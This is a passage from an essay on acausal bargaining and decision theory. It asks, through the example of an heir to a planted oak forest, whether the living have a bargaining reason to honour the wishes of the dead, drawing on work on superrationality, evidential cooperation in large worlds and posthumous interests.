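# Acausal bargaining and the weight of past cooperators who cannot take part

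## Cooperation and bargaining between agents who cannot meet

Acausal cooperation is a topic in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. It concerns agents who can never meet, talk or repay one another, but who may still have reason to act for one another's benefit because they reason alike or because each can predict what the other will do. Most writers on the topic have in mind agents in distant parts of the universe. The dead are a more familiar example, since their actions still affect the living, who can no longer affect them.

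Suppose a landowner planted an oak forest in 1820. Oaks grow too slowly for her to have sold the timber herself. She planted them for her descendants, and in return asked them never to fell the oaks on one hill. She is a past cooperator, someone from an earlier period who took later people's interests into account and can no longer act. Her great-great-grandson now owns the land. He makes his living from the rest of the forest, and the oaks on the hill would fetch a good price. He might spare them out of affection for the family or a sense of duty to the dead. Apart from those motives, if he reasons well and wants only to further his own aims, does he have a bargaining reason to comply, like the reason a party to a deal has to keep its side?

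The law will not supply one. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Ancestor Worship is Efficient*, complains that courts refuse to enforce many deals between distant generations that would benefit both. He cites the common-law rule against perpetuities, which stops a will from controlling property long after its maker's death. Saying that the dead deserve respect does not help either, since that is a claim of duty. Austin Chen made such a claim in *What We Owe the Past* (2022), and some of his readers discussed the bargaining argument. One wrote that past people were more likely to consider later people's preferences if they expected later people to honour theirs, which leaves room for trade. Another replied that the dead had their chance to influence us and get no extra control because they hoped for it. A third pointed out that part of the supposed trade is ordinary cause and effect, since children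 who watch a parent honour an ancestor may one day honour the parent. To rule out such effects, suppose also that the owner is childless and that nobody will ever learn what he did with the hill.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a copy

The argument that he might still have a reason begins with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $3. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($5 against $3, or $1 against nothing), so two players who follow this reasoning get $1 each when they could have had $3 each.

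Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of oneself in the same situation. Neither player can influence the other, and defecting is still the better reply to either choice. But two identical deterministic processes with identical inputs return the same output, so either both players cooperate and get $3 each, or both defect and get $1 each.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried a version of this on real people in 1983. He wrote to twenty friends, asking each for a single letter, C (cooperate) or D (defect), as their move against all nineteen others. Each would collect $57 if everyone sent C, but only $19 if everyone sent D. Hofstadter (1985) reports in *Metamagical Themas* that he had hoped for cooperation and did not get it. Of the first seven answers he describes, five were D, and one of the two C's came from a coin toss. Robert Axelrod, whose own research had shown how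 well cooperation does when players meet repeatedly, defected without misgivings. Sidney Nagel lost a night's sleep over the decision but also defected, because his choice would not affect anyone else's.

Hofstadter agreed with Nagel that the players don't influence each other, but thought Nagel had drawn the wrong conclusion from this. Two children who have no contact will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, because the same arithmetic holds for both. If reasoning alone determines whether to send C or D, all twenty players will reach the same answer, so each only needs to compare the result if everyone sends C with the result if everyone sends D. Hofstadter called people who cooperate on these grounds superrational.

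Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) gives a simpler version of the game, called the donation game. Again there are twenty players. Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, and sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. If all send C, each gets $38, and if all send D, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

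Real players are not copies of one another. The argument requires their choices to be correlated, meaning that another player is more likely to cooperate given that I cooperate than given that I do not. A near-copy who has forgotten one childhood memory will still almost certainly choose as I do, but as the differences begin to affect how we reason, I can infer less about the other player's choice from mine. Oesterheld says that even if he received such a letter, he would not think of his answer as determining everyone else's.

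### How the main decision theories judge the game

An agent who follows causal decision theory compares what each available act would bring about. In the donation game her letter changes nobody else's letter, so she sends D and takes the extra $5. She does the same against her copy. Oesterheld describes one way in which she can do better. Tell her today that someone will copy her tonight and make the copies play tomorrow, and she will bind herself at once to cooperate, since the binding will cause every copy to cooperate as well. This is no help to the owner of the forest, because the planter made up her mind long before he was born. The causal view has plenty of defenders. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, and only about 20% gave the rival one. (In that problem a predictor has already filled a box with money,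 or left it empty, according to its forecast of what the player will do.)

Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges each act by what she should expect on learning that she has chosen it. Against a copy, she should expect $3 if she cooperates and $1 if she defects, so she cooperates. In the donation game, she cooperates if she thinks the others are similar enough to her. Critics answer with cases such as the smoking lesion, in which a hidden condition causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking would be evidence of the condition, so an evidential reasoner apparently has to abstain, which almost everyone finds absurd. Sylvester Kollin's *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), a collection of objections and answers, summarises the usual reply, which is that the condition works through the desire to smoke. The smoker has already noticed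 this desire, so giving in to it gives her no further evidence about her risk of cancer. Oesterheld adds that similar reasoners do not correlate in the way that a gene and a habit do. If my procedure returns C, then logically every other instance of it also returns C, and one can take that into account while ignoring the gene.

Functional decision theory builds on this logical connection. An agent who follows it supposes that her decision procedure returns a certain answer, then works out what would be true wherever that procedure runs, including in her copy. She too cooperates with the copy. Nobody has yet formalized the theory clearly, so it is uncertain how far the connection extends to players who are similar but not identical.

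An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before she learned her own situation, and keeps to it afterwards. In the standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses her $100. But before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so the updateless agent pays.

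Evidential and updateless reasoners choose differently when players learn too much about each other's choices. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads each player's card and can predict almost perfectly what people in the area will send. He tells a player who has just written C that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so if she reasons evidentially, she crosses out the C. The others have heard similar news and do the same, so the prediction comes true. They would have had just as good a reason to defect if he had told them all that everyone else was cooperating. Players who had decided beforehand to cooperate whatever the postal worker said would do better.

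The owner of the forest can see the trees and is already certain that his ancestor planted them, so sparing the oaks gives him no further evidence of it. A causal reasoner would cut down the oaks, and an evidential reasoner apparently would too. Only an updateless owner, who asks what policy he would have chosen before he knew whether there was a forest, has an obvious reason to spare them.

### Modelling the other party, or resembling them

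Two mechanisms could link the owner's choice to the planter's. In acausal trade as people usually describe it, each agent does something for the other on the condition that the other reciprocates, and checks that condition by predicting or simulating the other. On this account, the planter planted because she predicted that her descendants would honour her request. She would not have planted if she had predicted that they would fell the trees.

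Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) relies on correlation between agents' decisions and does not require a model of any particular partner. Oesterheld, who called it multiverse-wide superrationality in 2017, starts from the view in physics that the universe is probably large enough to contain a great many agents, some of whom think about such problems much as we do but want different things. Suppose that someone cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can add 1 unit to her own cause, or 100 units to the causes of distant agents who value art or knowledge. Elsewhere, an art lover faces the reverse choice in a world full of interesting things and neglected pain. If she helps the art lover's cause, that is evidence that the art lover helps hers, and both causes then gain far more than if each agent had served only their own. In the forest example,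 the planter need never have imagined this owner. It would be enough that they think in sufficiently similar ways about whether to make some sacrifice for people of other times.

This use of the argument goes beyond what Oesterheld claims. He applies the argument to distant worlds because he thinks its conditions seldom hold on Earth, where we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices provide. Anthony DiGiovanni questions the argument even for distant worlds in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025). DiGiovanni expects agents to correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not, and agents gain little by compromising with someone who already wants what they want.

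The two mechanisms are also hard to separate. Johannes Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as the special case of acausal trade in which agents rely on similarity instead of simulation, and sees "no principled distinction" between them. To know what my choice is evidence of, I have to work out what a reasoner would do whose thinking and position are similar but not identical to mine, while that reasoner tries to work out the same about me, so ECL already involves a kind of mutual modelling. Treutlein does think the difference matters in practice, since humans might manage ECL, whereas full acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. The planter falls in between, since she could not simulate a great-great-grandson but could make a fair guess about what descendants in general are like.

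### A bargain that nobody negotiates

The donation game has only one way to cooperate, but the planter and the owner had many. She could have asked for one hill or for half the forest, and he could spare every oak or only the oldest. Even if two people are each sure that the other will cooperate, they still need to know what counts as cooperating. Bargaining theory is about such choices.

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set, which contains every combination of payoffs the parties could jointly bring about, and a disagreement point, which is the payoffs they get if they reach no agreement. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one feasible outcome for each bargaining problem. The best-known solution is the one John Nash proposed.

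Treutlein gives an example, adapted from Stuart Armstrong. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on Alice's aims or on Bob's. Alice gains one unit of utility for every unit that anyone spends on her aims. Spending on Bob's aims has diminishing returns, and each person who spends *x* on them produces √(2*x*) units of utility for him. If each spends everything on their own aims, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. These payoffs are the disagreement point. Both do better if each spends 2 on Bob's aims and the rest on Alice's. Alice then gets 8 from herself and 3 from Bob, for a total of 11, and Bob gets 2 from each of them, for a total of 4.

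They could also have spent 1.25 each on Bob's aims. Alice would then have 12.5 and Bob would be back at 3.16, so she would get the whole benefit of cooperating. At 2.5 each, Bob would have about 4.47 and Alice would be back at 10. Both gain from any amount between these two, though Alice would prefer the lower amount and Bob the higher, and no deal in this range can be improved for one without making the other worse off.

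Agents who cannot communicate cannot negotiate, so each has to guess which deal the other is carrying out. Treutlein suggests that a bargaining solution can serve as a focal point, an option that people converge on without communicating because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main station. A solution that follows from a few plausible axioms, such as that no feasible outcome would be better for everybody, might stand out to anyone who thinks the problem through. An agent that adopts this solution for its simplicity has some reason to expect that a similar reasoner will adopt it too.

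The same reasoning rules out solutions that someone tailors to himself. Oesterheld considers a player called Dennis, who would like the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis's reasons for favouring himself give the other players no reason to favour him. They each have matching reasons to favour themselves, and if Dennis acts on his, he should expect them to act on theirs. The same applies to an owner who decides that every generation except his own should honour its benefactors.

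Both parties can still gain from cooperating after a wrong guess. If Alice spends 1.25 on Bob's aims and Bob spends 2.5 on his own, she ends with 11.25 and he with about 3.82, which is better for both than no cooperation. A coordinated deal could have given her the same 11.25 and him 3.87, so they have wasted a little. Treutlein proves that the parties avoid this waste only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. A mismatch between generations could do more harm, because a planter who expected her descendants to settle on a rule that gives the dead nothing would have had less reason to plant.

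Treutlein acknowledges that the bargaining model fits ECL only loosely. In ECL, nobody makes offers or can walk out. A standard bargaining problem also allows only for full agreement or none, while real cooperators could form a smaller group and leave the rest out. The disagreement point is also hard to define, because agents who have never been in contact may have different ideas of what counts as doing nothing special. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions unpublished work according to which such differences between agents' options are enough to make ECL irrelevant. The collection's answer is that very different agents can still face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone who cooperates on these terms. This rests on the hope that other minds will find that way of framing the choice natural, which is hard to test.

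In the forest case, much depends on the disagreement point, the outcome without a bargain. If the planter would have planted anyway, out of love for her grandchildren, the forest would exist without a bargain, and the owner's compliance would not be in return for anything. If she planted only because she expected her request to count, the forest is a gain from cooperation, and it makes sense to ask what her share should be.

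Whether the owner has a bargaining reason to spare the oaks therefore depends on three questions. The first is whether the planter can still gain anything, since a bargain has to leave each party better off by its own standards and she will never see the hill again. The second is whether her choice can in some sense depend on his, since she made it in 1820 and he knows what it was. If both answers are yes, the third is how much weight her wishes should get beside those of the living, given that she has already given everything she had to offer.

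## What the dead and the absent can still gain

Whether the owner of the forest can still give the planter anything depends on what she wanted when she planted it.

Some of her wants concerned her own experience. She may have wanted to walk among the saplings, to enjoy her children's gratitude, or to feel sure that nobody would ever fell the oaks on the hill. Now that she is dead, the owner cannot give her any more of these experiences. She may also have had a world-directed preference, which is a preference about how the world goes. Only this kind of preference can still go well or badly after its holder dies. If she wanted oaks to stand on the hill, the standing oaks satisfy her preference, whether or not anyone feels satisfied.

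People often use the same words for wanting something to be safe and wanting to feel sure that it is. One test is whether the planter would have given up real protection for a pill that made her certain the hill was safe, on condition that someone fell the oaks the day after her funeral. If she would have, she only wanted peace of mind, and the owner can do nothing for her now.

### The case for posthumous interests

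Many philosophers have asked whether satisfying a dead person's preference benefits that person. The best-known argument that it does comes from Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher, who each published a version in 1984.

Suppose someone spreads a lie about me among people whose good opinion I value, and I never find out. Feinberg thinks the lie still harms me, because I had an interest in my reputation itself as well as in avoiding hurt feelings. If he is right, events can damage a person's interests without her noticing. People also have interests in what happens after they die, for instance to their children or their life's work. If a lie can harm me without my noticing while I am alive, it is unclear why the same lie would be harmless after I die.

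Pitcher argues that we can harm people who have died, even though death seems to leave no one to harm. Franchitti quotes him on the difficulty: "The dead, if they exist at all, are so much dust." His solution, as Hauskeller (2017) summarises it, is that the harm falls on the ante-mortem person, the person as she was when alive. Pitcher first argues that we can wrong the dead, which fewer people dispute. If I break my promise to someone who has since died, I wrong the person to whom I made it. He then argues that we can harm the dead in the same way. By the same reasoning, an owner who spares the oaks benefits the woman who wanted them to stand, rather than her remains.

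Epicurus gave the classic reason for doubt when he argued that death is not present while we exist, and that we no longer exist once it is. Ernest Partridge applied similar reasoning to interests in 1981. *The interests of the dead* quotes his verdict, "Nothing happens to the dead", and explains his argument that an interest must belong to someone, so no interests remain once the person has ceased to exist. Partridge adds that no later event can alter any moment of a completed life.

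Pitcher can accept that the dead have no interests, since on his account the interest belongs to the woman while she was alive. He still has to say when she benefits. If she benefits when the owner spares the oaks, nobody is there to receive the benefit. If she benefited in 1820, the owner seems to have changed the past. Pitcher replies that a later event can make something true of an earlier time without causing anything to happen then. If the world had ended under Ronald Reagan's successor, it would have been true of Reagan while he was in office that he was the second-to-last president. In the same way, it was either true or false of the planter in 1820 that she was working for something that would last.

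Critics respond that a new truth about someone does not improve her life. Some also accept that a slander the victim never discovers does her no harm, which is consistent but hard to believe. *Welfare and Harm After Death* defends the possibility of posthumous harm against one simple argument, but concludes only that events after a person's existence may affect her welfare, and concedes that its case is incomplete.

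Derek Parfit raised a different doubt, which also applies to the living. Suppose I meet a stranger on a train who tells me her ambitions, and I come to strongly want her to succeed. Years later she does, but I never hear of it. My desire has been fulfilled, yet it seems odd to say that my life has gone better. One remedy is to count only desires about one's own life. The planter's desire passes this test because the forest was her own project, but a mere hope that people in later centuries would have trees does not.

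### What a bargain requires

A bargain doesn't depend on settling any of this. A party's utility function represents which outcomes she prefers and how much she would give up for them, and it need not measure her welfare. Suppose the planter would have planted 60 acres if she had expected later owners to fell the oaks on the hill, and 100 if she had expected them to spare the oaks. Then the survival of those oaks was worth 40 acres of planting to her. Their survival could be a term of a bargain even if Partridge is right that she has no interests now.

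The same goes for Parfit's traveller. If he would have paid £5 towards the stranger's success, then another party could offer him her success, whether or not it makes his life better. The parties in Oesterheld's examples can also gain from things that don't affect their own lives. His suffering reducer, for example, gains even if she never hears that someone in a distant part of the universe has relieved suffering there.

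The timing of the benefit also no longer matters, because the bargain depends only on which possible future the planter preferred when she decided how much to plant. But this shows only that she was someone with whom a deal was possible. She has already planted all she will ever plant, and her preference does not settle whether the owner's choice now can be any part of what she planted for.

### Five conditions for a cooperator

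Oesterheld lists five conditions that must hold for an agent to gain from superrational cooperation. He wrote them with distant civilisations in mind, but they apply to the dead with few changes.

First, the agent must care at least partly about states of the world, not only about her own mental states or actions. Many people think of morality largely as rules for their own conduct. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, 23.6% described themselves as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, while 44.1% chose views that stress duty or character. An ancestor who cared only about never lying herself gains nothing from honest descendants. But people who refuse to lie usually also dislike it when others lie, and that preference can still be satisfied after they die.

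Second, the agent must care about the places where other cooperators act. The dead must have cared about later periods. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, inhabitants of another universe who care about nothing except Namuhs. However well they reason about cooperation, we can do nothing for them. We can also do nothing for a man who cared about nothing that would happen after his death. The planter asked her descendants never to fell the oaks on the hill, so she cared about the period in which the owner lives.

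Third, others must be able to work out what the agent values. This is easier for the dead than for aliens, whose values Oesterheld hopes to estimate from evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution. The planter, for example, named a particular hill. Most of the dead left no such record, but Oesterheld argues that rough knowledge is enough, since people help one another all the time without being able to describe even their own values in detail. The values of unborn people are harder to work out because they have left no record at all, though they may gain a great deal from what we do, including good experiences.

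The fourth condition mainly requires that other cooperators have some power to serve the agent's values. The dead planter meets it because the owner can leave the oaks standing. Sometimes the living have no such power because nothing remains to be done. A doctor who devoted her life to ending smallpox, for example, gains nothing from further efforts to end it. Oesterheld adds that the argument can guide an agent's own actions only if she has some power to benefit others, which the planter had in 1820 but no longer has.

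Finally, the compromise must produce gains, so that everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does. Oesterheld illustrates how this can fail with a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples. Each has 100 tons of steel, and using any of it for the other's goal sets back their own by the same amount, so they have no reason to trade. The planter and the owner can both gain only if she would have planted less, or nothing, without some prospect that later owners would honour her request.

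A dead person can therefore meet the first four conditions because of what she wanted and what the living can do. Whether she meets the fifth depends on why she acted.

### The conservationist and the former self

In *What We Owe the Past*, Austin Chen asks the reader to imagine being a conservationist who values species diversity above all and leaves a trust fund to save rainforests. In 2100, her grandchildren read her will and laugh. They have filled the Earth with six species chosen for cuteness, including puppies and axolotls, and spent her fund exterminating 99.99% of the others. Chen asks how she would feel.

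She is dead and feels nothing, but she wanted species to survive, she left clear instructions, and her heirs had the means to follow them. If she would have spent the money differently had she foreseen what happened, then her heirs could have offered her the survival of those species in a bargain. In a footnote, Chen suggests a different explanation of her loss, that her satisfaction while alive came from the future she expected, so heirs who betray that expectation turn her satisfaction into a kind of deception. On this account, a pessimist who set up the same trust without much hope would lose little when her heirs plundered it, even though she wanted the rainforests to survive just as much and was willing to pay for it.

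One reader of *What We Owe the Past* complained that Chen had slanted his example. Most readers like biodiversity and find the heirs repellent, the complaint went, but few would mind the heirs ignoring the dead woman's will if she had loved cuteness and they loved wild nature. This is a good objection to the essay as a moral appeal. In a bargain, though, what a party can gain depends on what she wants, not on whether the other side finds it attractive.

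The same reader thought that we owe the past nothing, because unpaid debts lapse when the people we owe them to die. A commenter replied with an example in which a friend who once did you a favour is out of town and asks you to mow an old neighbour's lawn. You agree, and your friend will never find out whether you did it. Then your friend dies unexpectedly. If your friend's ignorance didn't excuse you from mowing before, the commenter saw no reason why their death should excuse you now. The example does show that the friend's future feelings were never the reason to mow. But you had agreed to do it, whereas the owner of the forest never promised the planter anything.

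Chen also applies the idea to himself. At 17 he received Catholic Confirmation, committing himself to an hour of mass every Sunday for life. By 27 his relationship with the Church was more complicated, but he still went in 95 to 98% of weeks. He goes partly for ordinary reasons, such as meeting people and thinking about ethics, and partly because he wants his 37-year-old self to take his present commitments seriously. He calls ignoring his 17-year-old self's values "a kind of murder".

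A former self is much like a dead ancestor. He had preferences about what would happen, but he can no longer act and will never learn how things turned out. Justis, who edited the essay, suggests thinking of the arrangement as acausal trade between all the selves in one life. Each honours its predecessors' strongest commitments up to a point, and in return has some say over what its successors do. Chen liked this, though he said he wasn't sure he understood acausal trade. A single life is a poor test of the idea, because memory and habit connect the selves by ordinary cause and effect. Several readers felt they owed their past selves nothing, and one was puzzled that the wishes of dead parents seemed to bind him more than his own former wishes did.

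It is also unclear what the 17-year-old would gain. If he wanted to spend every Sunday at mass, he is getting that. But if he wanted to attend as part of living as a believer, weekly attendance by a man with doubts may give him very little.

### Stated and corrected wishes

A reader of *What We Owe the Past* gave a clearer case. At 20, Alex reads about a charity that installs play pumps, roundabouts that pump water as children play on them, and vows to give it money every month. At 30, he learns that the charity does more harm than good. If he could go back and explain this, his younger self would never make the vow. The reader concluded that such vows are a mistake because they stop people from acting on new evidence. In the bargain, too, it matters which of a person's wishes we serve. Alex's final aim was to improve the world, and giving to the charity was only a means to that. The older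 Alex therefore serves his younger self better by breaking the vow and giving to something that works.

Oesterheld calls this idealising a preference, and gives the example of a thirsty woman who asks to drink a glass of water without knowing that it is poisoned. Her idealised preference, the one she would have if she knew the facts, is not to drink it. He is much less comfortable with correcting people's values by moral argument. Some arguments are closer to tricks, and the order in which people hear them can affect which values they end up with, so there may be no single corrected version of someone's values. He thinks that in principle we should idealise other people's values in the way they would want, since we can then expect them to do the same for ours, but it is very hard in practice to find out what they would want.

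People also tend to conclude that others would agree with them if their mistakes were corrected. Oesterheld uses the term "superrationalizing" for using the theory of cooperation to justify what one already wanted to do. He is tempted to think that environmentalists would change their minds about nature if they understood how much wild animals suffer, but he also imagines an environmentalist deciding that Oesterheld would love untouched nature if he spent more time contemplating it. The owner of the forest might likewise tell himself that the planter, who cannot contradict him, would have wanted her family to have the money if she had known what oak would sell for today.

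The bargain suggests that a correction is legitimate only if the planter would have accepted it when she was deciding whether to plant, because she planted in the hope of getting something she wanted. She cared about the rest of the forest too, so she would surely have agreed that later owners might fell the oaks if a disease made them a danger to it, but she would hardly have planted in return for a promise that could be dropped whenever somebody needed money.

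Oesterheld would also leave out some wishes. People judge what happens near them more strictly than what happens far away. Someone may favour legalising cannabis and still be unhappy when her daughter smokes it. He argues that distant cooperators should consider only our views about distant things, because they can affect only what is far from us. If the same applies across time, an ancestor's strict rules for her own household need not bind people two centuries later. But a great-great-grandson is still family despite being far away in time, and the planter may have thought of him as part of her household.

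### Sacrifice as a separate reason

The living may also have a reason to honour the past that does not depend on what the dead can gain. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argue that if humanity unanimously chose to die out, it would wrong the forebears who sacrificed their lives, health and livelihoods for posterity. Their Unfinished Business Account concerns a person who goes beyond the call of duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably judging that this will enable someone else to achieve a greater good. The beneficiary wrongs her by failing to promote that good. In their main example, a stranger named Michael gives Jeff part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff drinks heavily after the operation and dies of cirrhosis four months later.

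Elizabeth Finneron-Burns criticises the argument in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She finds it unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and she objects that the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from coming into existence. She also denies that a beneficiary who falls short betrays anyone's trust, since trust requires a prior agreement. If I give my neighbours a million dollars hoping they will start a college fund for their children, and they renovate the kitchen instead, she thinks they have not betrayed my trust.

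In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours betray a trust but may be justified, because giving up the kitchen could be too much to ask of them. On their view a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so they don't need to say at what point its benefits are fully realised. How much we must do depends partly on how worthwhile the sacrifice would be without our help and on how much we would have to give up to help, and nobody can oblige us to give up more than she did herself. As for coming into existence, they point out that we are grateful to those who prevented nuclear war during the Cold War, although many of us would never have been born if it had broken out.

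The reply is convincing about agreement, since most people would think Jeff wronged Michael even if the two had never spoken. But it does not show that the dead gain anything. In the version that Campbell and Torpman (2023) published in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, Kaczmarek and Beard say that squandering past people's sacrifices wrongs them although it is "in no way worse" for them. A bargain could not work on those terms, because a party who is no worse off when the other side defaults had nothing to gain from the deal. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, moves even further from the idea of a debt, arguing that early extinction would be bad partly because it would cut short long projects such as science. On this view, the value of these projects gives us a reason to continue them regardless of what earlier contributors gave up.

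Kaczmarek and Beard hold that wasting a sacrifice is wrong because the beneficiary ignores the reasons the sacrifice created, not because he goes against the benefactor's wishes. Even if the planter's sacrifice was great enough to count, the forest's owner might make the most of it by felling the oaks on the hill and spending the money well. He would then have honoured her sacrifice while refusing the one thing she asked for in return.

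## Whether a decision already taken can depend on a later one

The planter made her decision in 1820, and nothing the owner does today can alter it. But for the two of them to be trading, she must have planted at least partly because of what he would do. One reader of *What We Owe the Past* thought that timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, made the case for such a trade "pretty straightforward". The reader was unsure how much difference it should make, but doubted that the answer was none. Written out, the argument has four steps:

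1. Earlier people left more to successors whom they expected to honour their wishes.
2. Their expectations tracked what those successors would in fact do.
3. So successors who are disposed to honour the wishes of the dead tend to have received more.
4. A successor who wants to do well should therefore honour those wishes, even when he already has what the dead left him.

### The bequest in figures

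Suppose the planter loses 2 units of value by planting the forest, and the owner gains 5 from it. He loses 1 by sparing the oaks on the hill, and she gains 4. If she plants and he spares the oaks, she gains 2 overall and he gains 4. If she plants and he fells them, she loses 2 and he gains 5. If she never plants, both get nothing. She therefore plants only if she thinks he is more likely than not to spare the oaks.

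Let *p* be the probability that she predicts his choice correctly, whichever way he chooses. An owner whose policy is to honour her wish receives the forest with probability *p* and keeps 4 of its 5 units, so he can expect 4*p*. An owner whose policy is to ignore it receives the forest only when she misjudges him, so he can expect 5(1 − *p*). Honouring is the better policy when 4*p* > 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 5/9, or about 56%. If she is right nine times out of ten, honouring yields 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and ignoring yields 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

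But once the forest is his, sparing the oaks leaves him with 4 and felling them leaves him with 5.

### Whether the gift depended on the heir

These figures assume that the planter gave only on a condition, but many people give without one. Another reader of *What We Owe the Past* recalled a grandfather who said he understood that a grandchild had a life of their own and wouldn't always want to spend much time with him. If some planters are like that, an heir who ignores their wishes still gets their forests. Suppose that a share *g* of planters would plant regardless, while the rest plant only if they predict compliance, with 90% accuracy. Honouring planters' wishes then yields 4*g* + 3.6(1 − *g*), and ignoring them yields 5*g* + 0.5(1 − *g*), so ignoring them is the better policy once *g* passes about 76%. If a planter has mixed motives, only the acres she added because she expected compliance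 can be her side of a trade.

Her prediction also has to vary with what the heir would do, and even an accurate prediction may not. Suppose nine heirs in ten honour the planter's wish, and a trusting planter assumes that everyone will. She is right 90% of the time, but she plants for the tenth heir too, and he ends up with 5 while the others end up with 4. With these payoffs, heirs who would honour her wish do better on average only if heirs who would ignore it are less than four-fifths as likely to receive the forest.

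The planter could hardly have assessed an owner born generations after her. At best she judged what descendants in general would do, so his choice is relevant only to the extent that it is correlated with theirs. That depends on how similarly people of different periods reason. One participant in the discussion of *What We Owe the Past* warned that informal discussions of timeless decision theory easily turn into "reference class tennis", where people argue over which group someone belongs to. The owner could get different answers by counting himself among landowners or among the few people who have read about acausal trade.

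Even if dutiful heirs did receive more, prediction might have nothing to do with it. Perhaps some families are loyal, so their older members leave large estates and their younger members respect the dead. Duty and inheritance would then be correlated through a common cause, as smoking and cancer are in the smoking lesion case, and a disloyal heir could not improve his inheritance by acting dutifully.

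*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) distinguishes choices that match because they come from the same reasoning from choices that match for some other reason. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 because they are doing the same sum. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and had one been green the other would still have been pink. When a planter works out what her heir would do, she and the heir are like two calculators doing the same sum. If they merely share a family temperament, their choices match for another reason. To show the difference, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal reasoner two binding commitments. He would gladly commit to taking only one box in Newcomb's problem if he could do so before the predictor made her forecast. He would not bother to commit to not smoking, since that could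 not remove the lesion. Similarly, if hearing of an heir's binding promise before she decided would have made the planter more willing to plant, then her decision depended on what she expected of her heirs.

So the argument may well be right about the history of some bequests. It is harder to show that the value of having been a dutiful heir is a reason to act like one now.

### Before and after the owner sees the forest

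Suppose the owner lives abroad and has never seen the estate. A solicitor writes to tell him that he owns it, doesn't say whether it has a forest, and asks him to sign an instruction about any oaks on the hill.

A causal reasoner notes that his signature cannot change whether there is a forest. If the chance of a forest is *b*, an instruction to spare the oaks is worth 4*b* and one to fell them is worth 5*b*, so he signs to fell them. An evidential reasoner calculates the expected value given each signature. If he signs to spare the oaks, there is a 90% chance that the planter foresaw it and planted, so he expects 3.6. If he signs to fell them, the chance of a forest is 10%, so he expects 0.5. He therefore signs to spare them, as do functional and updateless reasoners.

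Now suppose the solicitor's letter does mention the forest. The causal reasoner again signs to fell, comparing 5 with 4, and this time the evidential reasoner does the same. When the letter did not mention the forest, the chance that there was one was 90% if he signed to spare and 10% if he signed to fell. Now it is 100% whatever he signs. Statisticians would say that the letter screens off his choice, which was informative about the planter's decision only while he did not know what she had decided. Oesterheld draws the same conclusion, that "lack of knowledge is evidential power", from his story of the postal worker who tells players what the others will do.

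The updateless reasoner still compares 3.6 with 0.5, because he judges the policy as if he had not yet read the letter. The functional reasoner gets the same answer by asking what would be true if his decision procedure returned "fell". In that case the planter would probably have forecast his procedure differently, and so would probably not have planted the trees he has just read about. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* notes that even a timeless reasoner who updates on what he sees reaches the cooperative answer in a case with the same structure, although he does not always find the best policy in other cases. The reader who invoked timeless decision theory was therefore justified in drawing that conclusion.

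| How the owner reasons | Forest unseen | Forest seen | Average result if he always decides after seeing (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causally | fells | fells | 0.5 |
| Evidentially, with updating | spares | fells | 0.5 |
| Functionally | spares | spares | 3.6 |
| Updatelessly | spares | spares | 3.6 |

The evidential reasoner expects 3.6 if he can arrange to sign before learning about the forest, but only 0.5 if he has to learn first. He would therefore pay the solicitor up to 3.1 to keep quiet. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that a supposedly rational agent should expect information to harm him. David Lewis had already accused evidential decision theory of managing the news and of calling the ostrich's avoidance of information rational. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis but don't think Newcomb's problem proves his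 point, because other theories reach the same verdict there. The evidential reasoner who updates still has defenders. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* questions the confidence with which people claim that his approach "doesn't work".

He might avoid the problem by committing himself early. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out that to do this he must fully understand the situation and have a chance to commit himself before he learns the crucial fact. The heir abroad might manage it, but an owner who grew up climbing the oaks could not, because he knew about the forest long before he could have understood an argument about acausal trade.

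### The hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

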